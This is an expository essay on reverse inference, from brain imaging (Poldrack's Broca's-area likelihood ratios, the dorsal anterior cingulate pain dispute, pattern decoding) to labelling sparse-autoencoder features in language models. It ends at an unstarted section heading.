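# Reverse inference in neural network interpretability when components can be changed at will

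## What is reverse inference, and why did brain imaging depend on it?

Reverse inference is reasoning from activity in part of a system to the process the system is carrying out. The term comes from brain imaging. For example, a researcher sees a brain region become active while volunteers do a task, recalls that earlier studies found the same region active when people experienced reward, and concludes that the task is rewarding. Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated since the early 2000s how reliable such conclusions are.

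The same reasoning has reappeared in research on artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network computes its output, relies heavily on observing which internal parts respond to which inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the field with neuroscience and find similar bottlenecks in both, including the gap between information that is present in a system and information that the system uses. But while someone scanning a brain can mostly only watch it, someone with a copy of a network can record every number inside it, and can also delete, replace or amplify a part and run the same input again.

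### Poldrack's three steps

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) gives a coarse measure of activity at many points in the brain while a person lies in a scanner and performs a task. Researchers invented it in the early 1990s, and by the end of 2007 more than 12,000 articles mentioned it in their title or abstract. In 2006 Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" in the discussion sections of these articles. The argument he had in mind runs as follows:

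1. In the present study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In earlier studies, area Z was active when people were, as far as anyone could tell, engaged in process X.
3. So the activity in area Z shows that task A engages process X.

One of Poldrack's examples is a study in which people played an economic exchange game and could punish partners who cheated. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, became active when players punished effectively, and the investigators inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team scanned rats, found more striatal activity in animals that were suckling pups than in animals that had received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. Both studies relied on other researchers' experiments to link the striatum to reward. Poldrack admitted that nearly every imaging paper, his own included, explained unexpected activations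 this way.

Forward inference goes in the opposite direction, from a process the experimenter has set in motion to the regions that become active. The experimenter compares a task that uses the process with one that does not, and looks for regions where activity differs. Henson (2006) named the approach in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* and used it to choose between psychological theories. His example was a dispute about memory. When people recognize a word from a list, they sometimes remember the moment they saw it and sometimes just know that it is familiar. According to one theory, these judgments differ only in the strength of a single kind of memory; according to another, they draw on two distinct processes. Henson and his colleagues found that a region at the back of the brain was more active for "remember" judgments and one at the right front was more active for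 "know" judgments. A difference in strength alone should not make each region more active for a different judgment, so the result favored the two-process theory.

This kind of argument does not require any region to be specific to one process. It hardly matters which regions differ, as long as the overall patterns differ in kind and each process uses the same regions in every condition of the experiment. But the argument does depend on which theories are being compared. In a follow-up, Henson's group asked people how confident they were and found that the right frontal region was most active when confidence was low, whether the word was old or new. A defender of the single-process theory could now say that weak memories prompt extra checking, and that the region's activity reflected this checking.

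Forward inference requires the experimenter to already have a good idea of which process the task engages, and often nobody had one. Reaction times and error rates frequently fit several theories of how a task gets done. If a scan could reveal the process, psychology would have a new instrument. Poldrack (2008), in *The role of fMRI in Cognitive Neuroscience*, noted that reverse inference was especially common in young fields such as neuroeconomics and social neuroscience, where the underlying processes were mostly unknown. Reverse inference also spread to newspapers. A group that included neuroscientists and market researchers told readers of *The New York Times* that undecided voters felt anxiety at the words "Democrat" and "Republican", because a brain structure called the amygdala had responded strongly to them.

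### How much one activation is worth

The three steps commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because they infer "X" from "if X, then Z" and "Z". The argument would be valid if area Z were active only when process X was engaged, but few regions are that selective. Pessoa (2014), in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, describes the relation between regions and functions as many-to-many, meaning that one region takes part in several functions and one function draws on several regions.

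An invalid argument can still carry evidence. Poldrack used the weather to make the point. If it rains on 20 percent of days, clouds appear on 30 percent, and rain never falls without clouds, then a cloudy sky raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.67. Nobody could deduce rain from the clouds, but anyone would take an umbrella. The general rule for such updates is Bayes' theorem, which for a brain region reads:

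P(process | activation) = P(activation | process) × P(process) ÷ ( P(activation | process) × P(process) + P(activation | no process) × P(no process) )

The vertical bar means "given". P(process) is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the scan that the task engages the process. The rule can also be written in odds. The odds of the process after seeing the activation equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(activation | process) ÷ P(activation | no process). This ratio measures selectivity, or how much more often the region is active with the process than without it. A region that is active in nearly every task has a ratio close to 1, so its activity is almost no evidence of the process, however reliably the two occur together.

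Poldrack then estimated the ratio for a case in which reverse inference should work well. Researchers have associated Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, with language since the nineteenth century. He took BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers, placed a cube 20 mm wide in the region, and counted the comparisons that showed activity inside it. These included 166 of the 869 comparisons that dealt with language (19.1 percent) and 199 of the 2,353 that dealt with something else (8.5 percent). Dividing 19.1 by 8.5 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

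Someone who thought beforehand that a task was as likely as not to involve language should therefore move from 0.5 to 0.69. Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which ratios between 1 and 3 are weak evidence, those from 3 to 10 are moderate, and those above 10 are strong. A prior of 0.5 is also high, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task does not manipulate the process directly, which is when they have least reason to expect it. With a prior of 0.1, 100 of 1,000 such comparisons would involve language, and about 19 of those would show activity in the cube. About 76 of the other 900 would show it too. Language accounts for 19 of the 95 activations, so the probability is 0.20, which is double the prior but still means that the task probably did not involve language. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would take a likelihood ratio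 of 81.

The size of the region also matters. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four widths around the same point. The ratios in the table are his, and the probabilities follow from them by Bayes' theorem.

| Width of the cube | Likelihood ratio | Probability of language, from a prior of 0.5 | From a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
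| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Smaller regions are more selective, presumably because a large cube includes neighboring tissue with other functions. The region that researchers usually call "Broca's area" has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so a ratio of around 2 is probably the realistic one for published arguments.

These figures are rough. The database sorted experiments under broad headings such as "language" or "attention", while psychologists argue about much narrower processes. It also stored only the locations of the activation peaks that researchers had chosen to report, so counting them gives an imperfect estimate of how often a region is active. Poldrack presented the exercise as a proof of concept. He did not want to ban reverse inference, which he thought was useful for suggesting hypotheses, and he saw two ways to strengthen it. A researcher can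 look for a more selective region or network of regions, although experimenters can't control how selective a region is. Or the researcher can raise the prior by choosing a task that very likely engages the process or by adding behavioral evidence. For example, in a study of moral dilemmas, Joshua Greene and his colleagues inferred emotion from brain activity and also found that people took longer to approve of personally harming someone, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of emotional conflict.

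### What a scanner leaves out

If a region had a likelihood ratio of 100, a single activation would be strong evidence that the process was under way. It would not show that the region helped produce the process, because the region might respond to the results of the process or to something else that tends to happen at the same time. Forward inference has the same weakness. Poldrack pointed out that a comparison between conditions is correlational and cannot show that a region is necessary or sufficient for anything. His example is delay conditioning, a simple form of learning in which a signal comes to predict an event such as a puff of air to the eye. The hippocampus, a structure best known for its part in memory, is active during this learning, yet people with damage to the hippocampus learn just as well.

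Testing whether a region is necessary requires interfering with it, and a scanner only records activity. Lesions and stimulation gave neuroscience some causal evidence. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, a review of lesion studies, describes their great advantage over imaging as the causal link from the site of an injury to the resulting symptom. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* pools results from stimulation at 4,325 sites. But injuries differ in shape and extent from patient to patient, and a brain can often perform the same process in several ways, so an ability that survives the loss of a region does not prove that the region played no part in it.

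For most questions about healthy people, then, researchers had to infer what a brain region contributed from its activity. Activity can be a poor guide to contribution even when it clearly carries the relevant information. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could identify an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorized the object.

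### What a region does and what it predicts

In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes two claims that users of reverse inference tend to conflate. Predictive reverse inference is the claim that activity in a region reliably indicates a process, whatever the region's function is. Functional reverse inference adds that the activity indicates the process because the region's function is to carry it out. This claim is more demanding because if a region's function is to recognize written words, for example, its internal organization must be able to produce the effects of word recognition, and an account of the region should explain how.

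Weiskopf compares the predictive kind of reverse inference to the use of biomarkers in medicine. A biomarker is a detectable sign associated with a disorder or its progress. His examples are hemoglobin A1C, a blood measure, for diabetes and the gene BRCA1 for breast cancer. Some biomarkers are close to the cause of the disease. Harmful variants of BRCA1, for example, raise the risk of cancer by impairing DNA repair. A1C is a good basis for diagnosing diabetes even though it doesn't cause the disease. It rises because blood sugar has been high for some time.

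Activity in a brain region can be a marker, as A1C is. Suppose that region N1 carries out some process, and that N2 becomes active whenever N1 does, either because N1 drives it or because something else drives both. Activity in N2 then predicts the process as well as activity in N1 does, so further prediction cannot show that only N1 carries it out. Weiskopf gives the example of a pattern of brain activity that could indicate lying reliably enough for a court without being the activity that constitutes the intention to deceive. He thinks that most of the debate over reverse inference was tacitly about functional claims. The Bayesian calculation does not address those claims, because a likelihood ratio measures how well activity predicts a process, and N1 and N2 could have the same one.

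A component's general function is a separate question from the system's current state. An anatomist who asks what Broca's area contributes to speech wants an answer that holds across tasks and occasions, while a lawyer who asks whether a witness is lying wants to know about the witness's present state. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, a paper on the ethics and law of inferring such states, gives the example of anxiety. Researchers make volunteers anxious and record the resulting pattern of brain activity. Someone later observes that pattern in another person and concludes that the person is anxious. This conclusion is safe only if no other mental state produces the same pattern.

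Poldrack's three steps move between these questions. Step 2 cites earlier studies that associate a region with a process, and readers easily take that association for the region's general function. Step 3 concerns what is happening in the present experiment. Answering one question does not automatically answer the other. N2 is a good guide to the present state although it contributes nothing, and knowing what a region does in general does not settle what its activity means now if it has several functions, as many regions seem to. To judge a present state, an observer needs a high likelihood ratio, a reasonable prior, and some confidence that both still hold in the case at hand. Assigning a general function requires evidence about what depends on the component, and even a tight correlation is only indirect evidence of that.

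### The same argument about a network

A language model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are numbers fixed by training. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and has one activation per token. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can reflect an earlier "the dog". All the activations at one layer for one token make up a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and a pattern of activity across many neurons corresponds to a direction in that space.

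Early researchers hoped to explain networks neuron by neuron. But single neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads had the same problem, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A widely held explanation is superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a network representing more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that are not at right angles. A feature here is a direction that researchers treat as a unit of meaning. These directions can overlap with little interference as long as only a few are in use at once.

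To recover the features, researchers train a second, auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes in the activations of the first network at some layer, written x, and learns to rebuild them as a weighted sum (leaving out a constant term):

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, and each f is the activation of the corresponding feature on this input. The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers. Training rewards rebuilding x accurately and penalizes the total size of the f values, so most of them are zero on any given input. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the most prominent example, in which a team at the AI company Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that it labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", "code error"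 and "sycophantic praise". The rebuilding is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers at OpenAI replaced the real activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary is also not unique, because another training run can divide the same activity differently.

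Researchers label features by observing when they activate. They say that a feature fires on an input when its activation there is clearly above zero, and they usually name it after whatever it fires on most strongly. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes one feature, whose strongest tokens across 50 examples included "matrix", "rows", "theta" and digits, as a clean example of a structured-mathematics feature. The paper explicitly declines to claim that the feature causes any reasoning. Other researchers are less careful and easily move from "this feature fires on X" to "this feature represents X". Their argument has the form Poldrack described, with the feature in place of Broca's area and the collection of earlier inputs in place of BrainMap: the feature is active now; on earlier inputs it was active when the text contained mathematics;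 so the network is now representing mathematics.

A list of a feature's strongest tokens has the same gaps. It gives no estimate of how often the feature fires when X is absent, and in a large body of text that rate can matter more than anything else. If a feature fires on 90 percent of passages with symbolic mathematics and on 1 percent of all others, its likelihood ratio is 90. But if only 1 percent of passages contain symbolic mathematics, then in 10,000 passages the feature fires on 90 that contain it and 99 that do not, so fewer than half of its activations indicate mathematics. A researcher with access to the network can at least measure these rates over millions of passages, whereas Poldrack had to rely on the peaks that other laboratories had published.

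Better rates would still support only the predictive claim, whereas "represents", as most people use the word, is a claim about general function. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a feature with a clear description may have a weak or unexpected effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues note that the standard interpretations of features are based entirely on activations, not on how the features affect the model's behavior. They therefore adopt, as a working hypothesis, a stricter definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and if manipulating the part changes the role that the concept plays in the network's prediction. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds,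 and removing it makes the network fail at sums it used to get right. The tokens that activate a part most strongly are evidence only about the first condition, so testing the second requires an intervention.

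## What do the defenders of reverse inference claim?

Several philosophers and neuroscientists have argued that researchers can learn more from brain activity than Poldrack's figures for Broca's area suggest. Their defenses differ mainly because each tries to repair a different weakness of reverse inference. A dispute about pain that began in 2015 involves most of these weaknesses, so it is a useful case for comparing the defenses.

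### Is one region selective for pain?

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is a strip of tissue on the inner face of the frontal lobes. Researchers had linked it to pain, executive control, conflict between competing responses, and salience (what makes a stimulus stand out). Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, tried to establish which description fits best. They used Neurosynth, an automated database that then covered 10,903 imaging studies. It stores each study's activation sites and the words that appear often in the article. Neurosynth treats frequent use of a word such as "pain" as a sign that the study dealt with pain.

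The two neuroscientists picked eight points along the midline of the dACC and tested how activation at each related to four terms: "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). "Pain" passed their significance threshold at seven points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. They concluded that pain was the only process anyone could reliably infer from activity in the region.

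Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, thought the database could not show that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is selective for pain. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), he objected that three alternatives to pain were too few, since other researchers had linked the dACC to fear, to learning what things are worth, and to the control of automatic bodily functions. He compared the method to asking people whether they like green, fuchsia, orange or yellow best, and then announcing that green is the only color people like.

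Lieberman and Eisenberger had also searched Neurosynth's full list of terms, and "pain" had the highest Z-score at six of the eight points. But a Z-score measures how surprising the data would be if the term and the activation were unrelated. It rises with both the strength of the association and the number of studies, so a modest association in a large literature can have a higher Z-score than a strong one in a small literature. Yarkoni gave the example of a drug trial with 3,000 patients and a trial of talking therapy with 100. The drug trial may well produce the more significant result even if the therapy works better.

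Lieberman and Eisenberger had reasons for their choice. Probability estimates based on only a few studies can be inflated. The amount of data also could not explain the whole pattern, because "executive" had more studies than "pain" but no significant association. Still, claiming that one association is stronger than the others requires a measure of strength. When Yarkoni ranked the terms by their probability given the activation, the top three at one point in the dACC were "experiencing" (86 percent), "pain" (82 percent) and "empathic" (81 percent). At another point, the top three were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned". These rankings show that "pain" is not far ahead of all the other terms, but they do not establish a better account of the region, because some of the terms hardly name a mental process.

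Those percentages also depend on an assumption about base rates. Yarkoni explained in his second post, *Still not selective* (2015), that "pain" occurs in about 3.5 percent of the studies in Neurosynth and "memory" in about 16 percent. The database assigns every term a prior of 0.5 to stop common terms from swamping rare ones. Lieberman and Eisenberger cited this as a safeguard and acknowledged that a figure of 0.82 therefore does not mean an 82 percent chance of pain. That figure implies a likelihood ratio of 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6. The table uses Bayes' theorem to apply that ratio to other priors.

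| Prior for pain | Where the prior might come from | Probability of pain after the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A purely visual task | 0.04 |
| 0.035 | The share of studies in Neurosynth that use the word | 0.14 |
| 0.35 | The same share, if pain is ten times as common in life as in the database | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | Neurosynth's default | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | A task that very probably hurts | 0.98 |

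With the prior of 3.5 percent, Yarkoni found that activity at most points in the dACC gave a probability of pain no higher than 10 percent. He did not think this prior was right either, since nobody knows how common pain processing is outside the scanner. But any statement about what is probably happening in a particular study needs some prior, and the choice of prior often affects the result more than the scan does.

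Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, then checked the studies by hand. In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), they classified 240 studies that reported activation within 8 mm of one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain. Only 12 percent were about pain. Attention accounted for 19 percent, memory and emotion for 12 percent each, and language for 8 percent, according to a later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*. Lieberman's side replied in *Reply to Wager et al* (Torre, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016), which argued for computing probabilities with "fair priors".

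The hand count is strong evidence against using the dACC as a detector of pain. It is weaker evidence against a special association with pain, because 12 percent is more than three times the share of all studies in the database that use the word "pain". The two counts measure slightly different things, but both sides could be right, since activation could make pain more likely and still leave it unlikely.

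In the exchange that Yarkoni quotes, Lieberman and Eisenberger also distinguish a strong sense of "selective", in which pain and only pain activates the region, from a weak sense, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other terms of interest do. They said they had meant the weak sense. Yarkoni replied that nobody would understand the word that way. Readers of a title that calls a region "selective for pain" will expect to infer pain from its activity, which the weak sense does not allow.

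### Comparing rivals without priors

If the priors are guesswork, researchers can use a form of reverse inference that does not need them. Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, attribute this defense to the philosopher Edouard Machery, who argues that researchers should use an activation only to compare two named hypotheses. To do so, they calculate P(activation | process 1) ÷ P(activation | process 2). If the ratio is well above 1, the activation favors the first process over the second, regardless of the priors. Philosophers call this approach likelihoodism.

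Comparing two specific processes also largely avoids a problem with the Broca calculation. The ratio there had "no language" in its denominator, which is an average over every other process, weighted by how often researchers study each one. A new wave of studies on attention could change that average even if nothing about the brain had changed. Comparing specific processes makes unselective regions useful again, too. Suppose a region is active in 60 percent of painful tasks, 60 percent of rewarding tasks and 10 percent of language tasks. Its activity cannot distinguish pain from reward, but it favors pain over language by six to one.

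Psychologists often have two rival theories, as Henson did with recognition memory. Comparing them also guards against what Coltheart (2013), in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, calls the consistency fallacy, which is to offer data as support for a theory merely because they are consistent with it. If the data are equally probable under both theories, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the data support neither.

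Yarkoni made comparisons of this kind for the dACC. For each pair of terms, he kept only the studies that dealt with exactly one of them, which left a few hundred of some 11,000 studies. Pain activated parts of the region significantly more often than emotion or touch did, but not more often than salience, fear or the control of automatic bodily functions. With so few studies, the lack of a difference is not good evidence that the rates are equal. The differences he did find are also hard to interpret, because experimenters can easily cause real pain with a hot probe, while most emotion studies use pictures that upset people only mildly. A region that plays the same role in pain and emotion could therefore look specialized for pain. Dropping the priors does not solve this problem, because the likelihoods also depend on how strongly each experiment evoked the process.

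The main objection to likelihoodism is that a likelihood ratio cannot guide belief without a prior, and *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (Gandenberger, 2016) makes this case in general terms. If an activation favors pain over some other process by 4.6 to 1, but the other process is twenty times as common, then the other process is still more than four times as probable. Someone who wants to know what a person in a scanner is experiencing needs these posterior odds, but the likelihood ratio is enough to show what the scan contributes to a dispute between two theories. Machery's defense is most convincing for this second use.

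### Staying within one task

Poldrack calculated his ratio for Broca's area across every kind of experiment in the database. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, objects to this breadth. Researchers always know which task the person in the scanner is doing, so they should condition every probability on that task. Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan had made a similar proposal in 2013. In odds, the rule becomes:

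P(process | activation, task) ÷ P(no process | activation, task) = [P(activation | process, task) ÷ P(activation | no process, task)] × [P(process | task) ÷ P(no process | task)]

The first bracket on the right can be far larger than the ratio for all tasks together. Suppose that a region is active in 70 percent of reading tasks that make people sound out words, in 10 percent of reading tasks that do not, and in half of all other experiments because it is also involved in movement and attention. Across the whole database, its activity is only weak evidence of sounding out words, with a ratio of around 1.4, but within reading tasks the ratio is 7. Reading rarely engages the region's other functions, so they cause little confusion. Conditioning on the task also gives the prior a more definite meaning, since it becomes the probability that this particular task engages the process.

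Poldrack accepted Hutzler's analysis. He had mentioned the idea in 2006, and in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), he and Anthony Wagner had argued that reverse inference could work for the left prefrontal cortex. They reviewed evidence that processing the sounds of words and processing their meanings consistently go with activity in different places there. But in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) replied to Hutzler that researchers rarely use reverse inference within a single well-studied task. In his view, Hutzler had shown that the method works in a narrow set of cases outside its normal use.

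The problem is hard to avoid because, to estimate the first bracket, researchers need earlier runs of the same task in which they knew from some other source whether the process had taken place. They are most likely to have such data for tasks they already understand. For a new economic game or moral dilemma, they must borrow data from other tasks and decide which tasks are similar enough.

### Regions in context

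Klein (2012) addresses this decision in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. His example is a region on the underside of the left temporal lobe that some researchers had identified with recognizing written words. It is also active when people name pictures or patches of color, or read braille. Klein, a philosopher, compares such regions to the pistons in a diesel truck. The pistons usually power the truck, but when the driver switches on the engine brake, they compress air and slow it down. Their role depends on the ignition and the timing of the valves. Klein thinks a mechanic would learn almost nothing from a single function described abstractly enough to cover both roles.

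He suggests instead that researchers assign functions relative to a context:

1. In context C, the function of region R is F.
2. R is active in a new experiment.
3. The new experiment is an instance of context C.
4. So R is performing F in the new experiment.

Unlike Poldrack's three steps, this argument is valid, but its third line is hard to establish. Klein says the context is, strictly, the network of regions working together, and researchers use the task as a stand-in for it. Researchers also disagree about how to describe tasks. Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues found a region that was more active when people looked at faces than at houses, and took this as evidence for a specialized face module. Alumit Ishai's group examined the same contrast but regarded recognizing faces and recognizing houses as two forms of one process, so they attributed the difference only to different demands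 on that process.

Klein proposes studying networks first and regions later. He argues, for instance, that moral decisions activate much the same set of regions as imagining oneself in another person's position. If so, the differences that Joshua Greene's group found between types of moral dilemma may reflect varying demands on one network rather than separate pathways. Agatha Lenartowicz's team trained a classifier on published activation maps for four supposed components of self-control. It could tell most of them apart but had trouble distinguishing task switching from the others. The maps also overlapped considerably, so no component could be tied to a region of its own, even when its overall pattern was recognizable.

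Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson have also defended inference from whole networks. The strongest form of the idea is that a combination of regions can be selective even if no single region is. Yarkoni accepts a version of this when he says that joint activity in the dACC, the posterior insula and the periaqueductal gray, a structure in the brainstem, should raise one's estimate of pain. The size of the increase depends on whether the regions vary independently. Three independent regions with likelihood ratios of 4 each would give a combined ratio of 64. If the three are always active together, the ratio is still 4, because the second and third add no information.

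A network may also have several functions, in which case the original problem returns on a larger scale. How often this happens is an empirical question that Klein's approach makes it possible to answer. But the approach also exposes researchers to an error they could previously ignore: they may be "profoundly mistaken about which contexts there are".

### Patterns instead of places

A scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels. Older studies tested each voxel separately for a difference between conditions. In multivariate pattern analysis, also called decoding, researchers train a classifier on many voxels at once. A linear classifier multiplies the activity x of each voxel by a weight w, and chooses one category if the total is above zero and the other if it is below:

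w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0

Researchers train the classifier by finding weights and a constant b that separate scans with known labels, then test it on scans they held back. Weiskopf describes a study by Wager and others in which a classifier distinguished painful from merely warm stimuli with 93 percent sensitivity and specificity. Dividing 0.93 by 0.07 gives a likelihood ratio of about 13, compared with 4.6 for the single point in the dACC.

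Del Pinal and Nathan (2017), in *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that critics of reverse inference have mostly overlooked inference from patterns of brain activity. Inference from locations has to assume that a region does the same thing in the new study as in earlier ones, whereas inference from patterns assumes little about what any location does. Researchers record the patterns for process 1 and process 2 within the experiment and check which one the disputed task's pattern resembles. The evidence linking pattern to process therefore comes from the same people in the same scanner, rather than from earlier studies that used different tasks.

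Weiskopf thinks the argument relies on the unstated principle that if a decoder can distinguish the activity that two tasks evoke, the tasks involve different cognitive processes. One of his three objections to this principle is that classifiers are too sensitive. They can use any difference between the conditions, so if two tasks require different hand movements, activity in motor cortex may be enough to tell them apart even when the thinking involved is the same. A classifier can also give weight to voxels that contain no information about the condition. Suppose voxel A carries a signal plus some noise, and voxel B carries only the same noise. Subtracting B from A removes the noise and leaves the signal, so the best classifier gives B a large negative weight. Someone who took the weights as a map of where the process happens would wrongly include B.

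Weiskopf also objects that the weights are unstable. In one study he cites, researchers varied how simple the solution had to be. As the weights became more reproducible, with the correlation between repeated solutions rising from 0 to 0.5, accuracy fell from about 72 to 50 percent. In a comparison of six methods that favor simple solutions, the best performers agreed on the five most important regions, but the total number of regions they used ranged from 10 to 106, so accurate prediction does not identify one set of regions as responsible.

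Weiskopf's remaining objection concerns causation. A classifier that learns which brain activity goes with which stimulus is inferring a cause from its effect. Even when brain activity comes before a behavior and predicts it well, intervening on that activity need not be a good way to change the behavior. He borrows an example from marketing, in which only about half of the customers most likely to leave a company were among those who responded to appeals to stay.

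Del Pinal and Nathan could accept much of this. As Weiskopf notes, they sometimes say that reverse inference should establish which processes a task probably engages, not how the brain carries them out. For that purpose, it does not matter much if the weights are unstable or the voxels are only markers. But a classifier that relies on hand movements would still mislead them about which processes are involved, and patterns, like regions, can have multiple functions. One team trained a classifier on activity in a parietal region while people moved their eyes left or right, then applied it unchanged to the same people doing arithmetic. It identified addition with rightward and subtraction with leftward movement about 55 percent of the time. This modest result does not show whether the pattern indicates eye movement, some part of arithmetic, or an operation common to both. Lieberman and Eisenberger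 had a related worry about studies that decode pain, because a classifier trained on pain and no pain has not been trained to distinguish pain from working memory.

J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) criticized a closely related principle, which they named the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false because a decoder reveals what information an outside observer can extract, which may be more than the brain uses. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) gives the example of primary visual cortex, where activity helps a classifier distinguish complex visual features, although there is little reason to think that the region computes with them. Weiskopf makes the corresponding complaint about reverse inference, that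 many decoding studies make functional claims on evidence that supports only predictive ones.

### Hypotheses worth testing

Calzavarini and Cevolani think much of the debate confuses two uses of reverse inference. Reverse inference is a case of what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, in which someone notices a surprising fact and has reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true because it would make the fact unsurprising. In strong reverse inference, researchers accept the process that best explains the activation. In weak reverse inference, they conclude only that the process is worth investigating.

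On this view, Lieberman and Eisenberger made a strong inference and ran into familiar objections to inference to the best explanation. Since they mainly compared four candidates, pain might have been only the best of a bad lot. The two sides also didn't agree on how to rank explanations. Yarkoni favored the probability of the process given the activation, whereas Poldrack in 2006 had also used the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the activation changes that probability. The two measures can rank explanations differently. The word "motor" appears in about 18 percent of the studies in Neurosynth. Even if activation in the dACC were no evidence for motor processing, the probability of "motor" would stay at 0.18, above the 0.14 for "pain" in the table, although "pain" would have the higher likelihood ratio.

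Calzavarini and Cevolani conclude that Yarkoni was too pessimistic when he wrote that researchers can conclude "almost nothing" about pain in a particular study from activation in the dACC. They are right that the choice of measure needs more work, but a different measure would not have supported the claim that the dACC is selective for pain. At the point where "pain" scored 82 percent, the likelihood ratio for "pain" is about 4.6, which is lower than the 6.1 for "experiencing" and only slightly higher than the 4.3 for "empathic".

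Weak reverse inference avoids these difficulties because it needs to provide only a reason to test a hypothesis, not a high probability that the hypothesis is true. In one example that Calzavarini and Cevolani describe, researchers studied 301 people with unusual numbers of sex chromosomes, whose cortex was thicker in some places and thinner in others. They compared these places with Neurosynth maps for 50 topics and found links to emotion, pain and attention, among others, which they presented as suggestions for later imaging work. Another team divided the striatum, the structure that Poldrack's examples associated with reward, into five zones. It found that one zone was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had usually assigned to the cortex. A third group found that part of the premotor cortex was active in studies of memory, imagination and deception, and proposed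 a new process, "sequential processing", that might be common to all three.

Poldrack and other critics of reverse inference had already accepted its use for suggesting hypotheses. Wager, for example, considers Neurosynth a good tool for this purpose. One might object that this defense gives up the inference itself. Calzavarini and Cevolani also admit that no sharp line separates suggesting a hypothesis from supporting it, since researchers choose what to test partly by what seems plausible. A poor suggestion can also misdirect research, as Wager and colleagues feared would happen if the field accepted the dACC as selective for pain. And a suggestion's usefulness depends on the tests that follow. One later project, *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), scanned the same 23 adults during threats of electric shock, a difficult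 cognitive task and painful heat, to investigate whether the region's role in all three is to help people adapt their behavior. This comparison is better controlled than a search through abstracts, but it still relies on recording activity.

### Which defenses stand in for causal evidence

Suppose a neuroscientist could switch off any brain region for a minute without harm. She could test whether the dACC contributes to pain by switching it off while a volunteer held something hot. She would no longer have to accept that function because it best explained a set of activations, or look for the region's contribution in a classifier's weights. Strong reverse inference, and decoding when researchers use it to assign functions, are in this respect substitutes for causal evidence that neuroscientists mostly lack. The network defense is partly a substitute too, because researchers infer that regions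 work together from seeing them active together, and she could test this directly. She would still have to consider context, as Klein argues, because removing a piston affects an accelerating truck differently from a braking one.

The other defenses address problems she would still have. She would have to ask how probable her result was under each rival hypothesis, as Machery does, and take account of the task, as Hutzler does. With thousands of places to choose from, she would want to use weak reverse inference to help her choose where to start. If she wanted to know whether a patient who could not speak was in pain, she could not find out by switching off the dACC. She would need a reliable marker of pain, such as a well-tested decoder, and a reasonable prior for patients in that condition.

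## What can changing a component show that watching it cannot?

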